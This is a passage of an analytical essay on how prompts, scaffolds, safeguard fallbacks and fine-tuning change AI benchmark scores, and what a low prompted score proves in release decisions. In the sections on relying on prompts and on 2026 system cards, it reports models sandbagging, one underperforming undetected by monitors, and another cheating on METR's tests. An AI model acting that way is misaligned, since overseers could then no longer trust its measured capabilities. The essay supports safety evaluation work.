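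The difference between Opus 4.5's 42% with CORE-Agent and its uncorrected 78% with Claude Code is a fairer measure of the scaffold's effect than the difference between 42% and 95%. The 95% is a hand-corrected score, which the leaderboard gives only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and the same corrections might raise the CORE-Agent score too.

#### Why the scaffold mattered

The HAL team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. To help tell which explanation is right, an evaluator could remove the instructions from CORE-Agent and run Opus 4.5 again.

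In February 2026, METR found that Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and the simpler ReAct, which gives some support to the second explanation. Claude Code has much more elaborate prompts, tells the model to keep to-do lists and can start helper agents. If Anthropic's tuning had made Opus 4.5 much better in Claude Code generally, METR should have seen some benefit. METR used different tasks, though, so tuning could still have mattered more on CORE-Bench.

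METR had also chosen a suitable scaffold for each model. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, METR's more complex scaffold, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The HAL team had used CORE-Agent for every model because it assumed models and scaffolds were only loosely connected. It now doubts this and is looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

METR's transcripts show some ways the developers' programs may limit a model's performance. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited queries to a function, the agent used most of them on a script that never printed the results. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR points out that people mostly use these programs interactively and often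 check the work, whereas its test agents work alone.

These impressions come from particular runs and don't measure how often each mistake happened. But together, the two comparisons show that an evaluator can't assume a model will perform its best with either a standard scaffold or the developer's own.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The same problem arose in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with human players. Its Standard harness, or scaffold, gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

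In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to this harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, a method called compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

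ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives these scores on a set of games that isn't public (in percent):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter (reasoning kept, compaction on) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
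| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than in the Standard harness at the highest. ARC Prize now reports both types of score and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

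Readers soon mixed up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, was 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

A similar claim followed about Claude Opus 5, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.16%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for the same model in a harness made by Strands, which develops software for building agents. The harness logged the game in a file the model could search and let the model write and run programs. The model wrote 734 programs over 25 games.

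The 70-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. Strands ran the test itself, using 25 games, the same number as in ARC Prize's public demonstration set, which developers can study in advance. When ARC Prize tried Astra with similar tools, it described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It also noted that its human testers couldn't run code. Still, Opus 5 wrote the programs itself. If the result holds up, it shows that the model can solve these games when it can run code, which couldn't be inferred from the 30.16% score.

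### Refusals and answers from another model

Anthropic's safeguards caused a different dispute in June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers screen each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Fable 5 never receives the prompts they flag. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged prompts instead. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback.

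Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second with the fallback on, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals were counted as failures.

If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 37.6% of the questions (93.18% − 55.56%), so Fable 5 refused at least that many. Fable 5 refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

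#### Which number is right?

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used the fallback because refusals were so frequent. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, also counted fallback answers, which occurred on about 8% of the tasks in its overall index. The argument for counting them is that customers with the fallback turned on receive these answers.

The argument against counting fallback answers in Fable 5's score is that they come from another model. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists a score of 92.42%, apparently for GPQA Diamond, which is less than one point below Fable 5's score with fallback. A customer could therefore get nearly the same result on this test by using only the older model, Opus 4.8.

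Counting refusals as failures avoids crediting Fable 5 with another model's work, and the resulting score reflects what a customer without the fallback receives. But this method treats a blocked question as if the model didn't know the answer. METR's elicitation guidelines would class such a refusal as a spurious failure.

Both scores accurately describe the service, one with the fallback and one without, but neither measures what Fable 5 knows about science. An evaluator would need to test the model without the classifiers to measure that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that such a score would describe a version the public can't use. That matters to a customer, but not to someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do.

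Counting refusals as failures may hardly change a model's score on a broad test. It lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect is large when a test has many questions on the flagged subjects.

Another option is to compare models only on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did this after Fable 5 refused about 35% of its tasks. On the rest, Fable 5 scored 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the subjects that the classifiers flag.

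Finding out which model did the work also takes some care. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 could take over from Fable 5 mid-task, and only a separate log recorded the switch. An evaluator who read only the answers could have credited them all to Fable 5.

#### The same problem in later versions

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, reports scores with and without fallback for the next version. On SRE Bench, other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with their help, and 10.69% when every task with such help counted as a failure. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 tasks, which allows a third calculation:

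| What counts | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with help allowed | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| All tasks, with help counted as failure | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Only tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The last figure may be high because the tasks that triggered no safeguard were easier. The middle figure is probably too low, since Fable 5.1 may have done much of a task before a classifier interrupted it. LatchBio found that on several of its biology tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. The model had typically run four commands before a refusal.

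The safeguards can also change. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs a software engineering test called APEX-SWE, then measured a score of 54.8%, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which also flags harmless programming requests. A score for Claude Fable 5 therefore needs to be reported with the date and the safeguards in place, as well as the prompt and scaffold.

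### No comparison with a fine-tuned Claude

These disputes concern model versions, prompts, scaffolds, safeguards and faults in the tests. None involves comparing a prompted Claude model with one fine-tuned for the task. Even the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench is a difference between two scaffolds.

Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison. Vals AI lists the weights of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as private, so outsiders can't download the models and train them. An evaluator would need Anthropic, or a company working with it, to offer fine-tuning as a service, and none of the evaluators in these disputes reports using such a service. Anthropic can fine-tune its own models, and did so in 2024 when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities.

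On tests where Claude still fails often, the published scores therefore don't show how much fine-tuning could raise them.

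## What a low prompted score supports in a safety decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit on what people could do with it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* includes this requirement in its definition of a capability evaluation, which should produce a score that the model won't exceed in actual use. A prompted baseline is a score the model has already reached, so a developer needs further premises to justify release based on a low score.

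Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The model scored low on the test when evaluators prompted it.
2. Nobody with access to the model could get a much higher score from it.
3. People who can't get the model to do the test tasks can't get it to help much with the real harm.
4. This will stay true for as long as people can use the model.
5. Releasing the model therefore adds little risk of this kind.

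The test provides only the low score, and concluding that the model can't do real harm takes a further inference. That inference is reasonable when the test tasks are easier parts of a harmful project, since a model that can't break into a practice network probably can't break into a defended one. It is weaker when a person works with the model, because an agent that fails a whole simulated attack through bad planning might still be able to write the one program that a competent human planner needs.

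A model's score can rise after release, because people keep finding better scaffolds and training methods. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can repeat the test every few months and add safeguards if the score rises. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies other people have downloaded.

The remaining claim is that nobody could get a much higher score. The essay defends it with one argument for evaluators who only prompt and another for those who fine-tune.

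### Relying on prompts

A developer that relies on prompts would start with a helpful-only model. The developer would then argue that it has listed the behaviours that could lower the score, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. The essay's list includes an aversion to harmful tasks, a tendency to imitate humans even when the model could do better, and sandbagging.

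Any list of possible reasons for a low prompted score may be incomplete. Before the experiments, nobody would have listed missing placeholder text as a reason for Qwen's mathematics results, yet Qwen scored 19 points lower without it. Princeton's HAL team didn't expect its standard scaffold to lower Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than 30 points. Helpful-only training wouldn't have fixed either problem. Reading transcripts helps only with causes that are visible in them.

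The claim about training has a different weakness, because training can remove a habit only if the model shows it during training. A general aversion to harmful tasks would probably appear then, so the essay calls it unconcentrated. A model that held back only on one strategically important kind of task might never do so in ordinary helpful-only training, so the training wouldn't correct it.

To argue that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely, the essay suggests checking whether the model can think of the idea, whether scores rise smoothly from smaller models to larger ones, and whether the model does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. A model that failed easy tasks and passed hard ones would look suspicious. But many abilities develop unevenly even without sandbagging, and for some, such as fooling a monitoring system, nobody knows what score to expect.

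According to the essay, the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. Developers can no longer take that for granted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected by monitors, in tests that pushed it to evade them. This doesn't show that Astra holds back when nobody asks it to, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But to rule out sandbagging as the cause of a low score, a developer now has to argue that the model is not inclined to sandbag, rather than that it can't.

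### Relying on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for the specific ability can correct narrow sandbagging, as well as many mundane problems, if two conditions hold. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, and the training must then remove the underperformance.

The condition about the training tasks is hard to meet because dangerous tasks are scarce. In the essay's example, an evaluator has ten such tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, in which case training doesn't correct the problem. Evaluators may also make the training tasks different from the test tasks so that training doesn't simply teach the answers. The more the two sets differ, the more likely a problem is to appear only in the test set.

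Training can remove underperformance only if it penalizes it. If a human grader can't tell the model's best work from its mediocre work, both earn the same reward. Human demonstrations have a similar problem when the model's best approach differs from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse, as the password-locked models did when trained on weak demonstrations.

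Even a good training signal may be too faint. If the model underperforms on one training task out of 200, fixing that task would raise the average score by at most half a point, a gain that is easy to miss among other changes. That is a minor problem for an evaluator who cares about the average, but a serious one if success on any single task would be dangerous. Reinforcement learning also needs the model to try a good approach occasionally, although the essay notes that people can suggest an approach the model has avoided and check whether it follows the suggestion.

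The essay's author still expects supervised fine-tuning to work in many cases, because "don't hold back" is a simple lesson that shouldn't take many examples. Experiments on password-locked models support this, but they can only confirm that a method recovers a score already seen, and can't reveal a higher one that nobody has elicited. So although fine-tuning rules out explanations that prompting leaves open, including ordinary lack of practice, it doesn't prove that a low score is the model's limit.

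### Who could use the model

How much elicitation a developer has to try depends on what the people with access can do to the model:

| Who has access | What they can change | What the evaluator should try |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the service | Prompts, their own scaffold and tools, the number of attempts | Strong prompts and scaffolds with many attempts, on a helpful-only model in case users get past the refusals |
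| A customer with fine-tuning access | All of that, and the weights, within the limits of the service | Fine-tuning through the same service, with its data checks switched on |
| Someone holding the weights | Everything | Removing refusals and training for the specific ability, on a budget such a person could afford |

Suppose a developer considers a model too risky if it can solve 30% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model solves 10% with a first prompt, 15% with the best prompts and scaffold an evaluator can find, and 45% after fine-tuning. The prompted results give some support for offering the model as a chat service, but none for publishing its weights. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, the decision depends on whether a customer could get harmful training examples past the developer's checks.

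A developer that keeps its weights private still has to consider the last row if someone could steal them. A thief could also run the model without the separate programs that screen prompts and answers, so results from a test with those programs running would be weak evidence of what the thief could do.

The essay uses a hypothetical team of 100 full-time contractors to represent human attackers. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each is probably more skilled. The contractors can also read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning. But no team can represent everyone who will work on an open-weight model over the following years. A developer can forecast that progress but can't take the weights back if the forecast proves too low.

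### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attempted this assessment before the release, using a nearly finished version of the larger model.

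OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could continue training gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The staff then took the attacker's role, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They left out a third area, AI research, because they judged the model far from dangerous there.

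OpenAI used the results in applying its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both areas.

#### What the training changed

Removing the refusals was not difficult. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA.

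Fine-tuning raised some biology scores substantially. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and training with a web browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though its training had included material on this task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. Its average score on four outside tests was about the same as o3's.

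The training added very little to the model's hacking ability. This was tested with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 and only slightly above the original model, a difference within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing rarely did. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the model's earlier training had already tried to correct, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

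Two other methods, supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts and a scaffold that chose the best of several possible actions at each step, did no better, each adding less than four percentage points. Giving the model many attempts would help more, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

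The prompted score of 0 in biology was no evidence of how much the model knew, while the low prompted score in hacking turned out to be close to the best that a skilled team could get with several kinds of elicitation. The absence of refusals on the hacking tasks suggested this, but the training runs were needed to confirm it.

#### How much the study settles

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. METR contributed to the risk assessment and published a summary of its input, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

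Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might put some of it back.

The hardest hacking test was also very small, with only five simulated networks. Every model failed all five unless it received hints. If each network counts as one task, the Wilson interval for 0 out of 5 extends up to a 43% success rate. The result shows that these networks were too hard for the models without hints, but it doesn't put a tight upper limit on how often they would succeed on similar networks.

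When assessing gpt-oss as an open model, OpenAI gave extra weight to how much it would add to what people could already download. On most of its biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a danger in comparing new models with existing ones, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

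The conclusion about absolute risk relies heavily on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If o3 was closer to High than OpenAI thought, it is less reassuring that a model is slightly weaker than o3.

### Safety margins

A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation by acting before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. If s is the score, m the safety margin and t the threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous when

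s + m ≥ t

Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 40% and the margin is 15 points. The score plus the margin is 55%, so the developer has to take the precautions it planned for a model at the threshold, even though nobody has seen this model score 50%. With a score of 34%, the total would be 49% and the developer could go ahead.

The 15-point margin has to cover several kinds of error at once. On a test with 100 tasks, the 95% interval for chance error extends 9.6 points either side of a 40% score, which leaves only 5.4 points for gains from better elicitation. With 1,000 tasks, the interval extends 3 points either side and leaves 12. Adding the errors together like this is cautious, because they are unlikely all to be at their worst at the same time.

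Some of the margin also has to cover the time until the next test. In its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to set its warning levels low enough that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous level between rounds of testing.

A developer needs some idea of the elicitation gap to choose a sensible margin. For the hacking tasks in the gpt-oss study, a 15-point margin would have more than covered the gain from the extra elicitation the researchers tried. The same margin would have been too small for the biology questions that the model refused, where the score rose from 0 to above 20%.

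The best way to set the margin is probably to fine-tune an earlier model on the same kind of task, measure the gain, and add an allowance in case the new model gains more from fine-tuning. The developer would still have to fine-tune some models, but not every one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* accepts that elicitation needn't remove all underperformance if the margin covers what is left. A guessed margin makes the calculation look precise without ensuring that the margin is large enough.

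### What companies have reported

Outsiders have often found it hard to tell whether a developer's elicitation was good enough. In September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and found that they did no better than the best public model it had evaluated. METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The results therefore supported only a statement about what METR had seen the models do.

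Anthropic acknowledged the following month that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the resulting gap was small. That may have been right for its models and tests, but in the later HELM study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14 points on one benchmark just from reasoning before it answered.

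#### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' published results mostly didn't support their claims of safety. Part of his complaint concerns elicitation, and he offers these examples:

| Developer | Test | Reported result | Result with other elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Part of RE-Bench | 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.51, measured earlier by METR |
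| Meta | One set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, by outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Its only test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72, after DeepMind allowed several attempts |

In the Anthropic example, the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's setup, so the apparent effect of elicitation was about ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap between the two sets of scores may come from how each ran the test. Stein-Perlman also says he picked his examples by hand because the companies publish too little for a systematic study. His examples show that large gaps happen, but not how common they are.

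Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its test couldn't support it, and Meta would have cleared a dangerous model by the same reasoning.

His other complaint is that the companies don't explain how their results lead to their conclusions. On OpenAI's biology tests, o3 did well on one and matched or beat the human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't explain why these scores put o3 below that level. Since OpenAI later compared gpt-oss against o3, the missing explanation affects that study too. Readers need to know what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, and better elicitation wouldn't have provided that.

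#### System cards in 2026

Developers now say more about refusals and elicitation in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives two scores on each of its tests for High capability in biology. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a success (all figures in percent):

| Test | Score | Adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
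| Finding errors in published procedures | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment raises the score on the test of practical knowledge above the threshold. With 60 questions, the results work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Counting all 16 as successes is deliberately generous, but excluding them still gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is above the threshold. Adding a fixed margin of 15 points to the original 63.3% would have given only 78.3%, which is below it. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and applies the matching safeguards.

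The adjusted scores can instead overstate the difference in ability between models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to those refusals rather than to greater ability.

A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For this level, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, which scored about the same as the ordinary version. On predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. On predicting which animal cells a group of bat viruses could enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology.

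The helpful-only scores make refusals an unlikely explanation for those results, but they don't show what training on the tasks would add. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability. A lower bound below a threshold doesn't by itself show that the model is below the threshold. The gap must also be larger than any plausible gain from these methods. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

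OpenAI did not face this difficulty in cybersecurity, where it decided that Astra had reached Critical. In supervised tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. A lower bound on capability is enough for a developer's decision when the model has already done the dangerous thing.

Anthropic also tests helpful-only versions of its models. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, while the ordinary version refused. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the company sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, a check Anthropic called "lightweight", as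 quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Such a check can reveal causes of low scores that a person would need weeks to find, but it can miss underperformance that looks like an honest mistake.

Outside evaluators may also base their judgement on evidence other than the test score. In June 2026, METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. This inference seems reasonable for a model that continues the trend, but it would be much less reliable for one that departed from it. METR also relied on OpenAI for the other benchmark results.

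METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company a legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could cause serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These investigations need far more access than a prompted test.

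#### The European code of practice

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches what the relevant malicious users could manage. The code lists fine-tuning as an example of a suitable technique, alongside better prompts, tools and scaffolds, but doesn't require it for every test. A developer could therefore argue for prompting alone when the likely attackers can only prompt, but would have trouble making that argument for a model whose weights anyone can download.

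### Choosing between a cheap test and fine-tuning

A developer with a limited budget can test many more abilities by prompting than by fine-tuning. It can also repeat the tests on each new version and notice a sudden change that a single expensive study would miss. Fine-tuning for a dangerous ability also creates a more dangerous model that the developer has to protect. OpenAI, for example, did not release the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss models.

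Prompting is easiest to defend when a model is far from dangerous. If the model fails tasks much easier than the harmful ones, a full study would be expensive and would probably produce another score near zero. Stein-Perlman, despite his criticism of the companies, considers easier tests and weak elicitation acceptable if they show the need for a full evaluation early enough for the developer to run it before the model becomes dangerous.

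For example, a developer might run a cheap, easy test on every model and start fine-tuning only when the score passes 20%. This is safe if no model scoring below 20% on the easy test could pass the danger threshold on the hard one after fine-tuning. The easy test can't verify that assumption, so someone has to fine-tune at least a few models that scored below 20% to check it.

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the prompted score is near a threshold, where a modest gain would change the decision, and when nobody has measured the gap between prompted and fine-tuned scores for that ability. Machine learning researchers have long reported both scores when they want to know the best a model can do on a task. Fine-tuning also costs much less than the original training, so a developer that can afford to build a large model can usually afford to fine-tune it to test for a few of the most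 serious risks.

A low prompted score is even weaker evidence of safety when a model's weights are published, because the people who download them will have training methods that don't exist yet. During 2024 and 2025, developers learned how much reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could improve existing models. An earlier test, even one with careful fine-tuning, would have understated what people could later build from the same weights.
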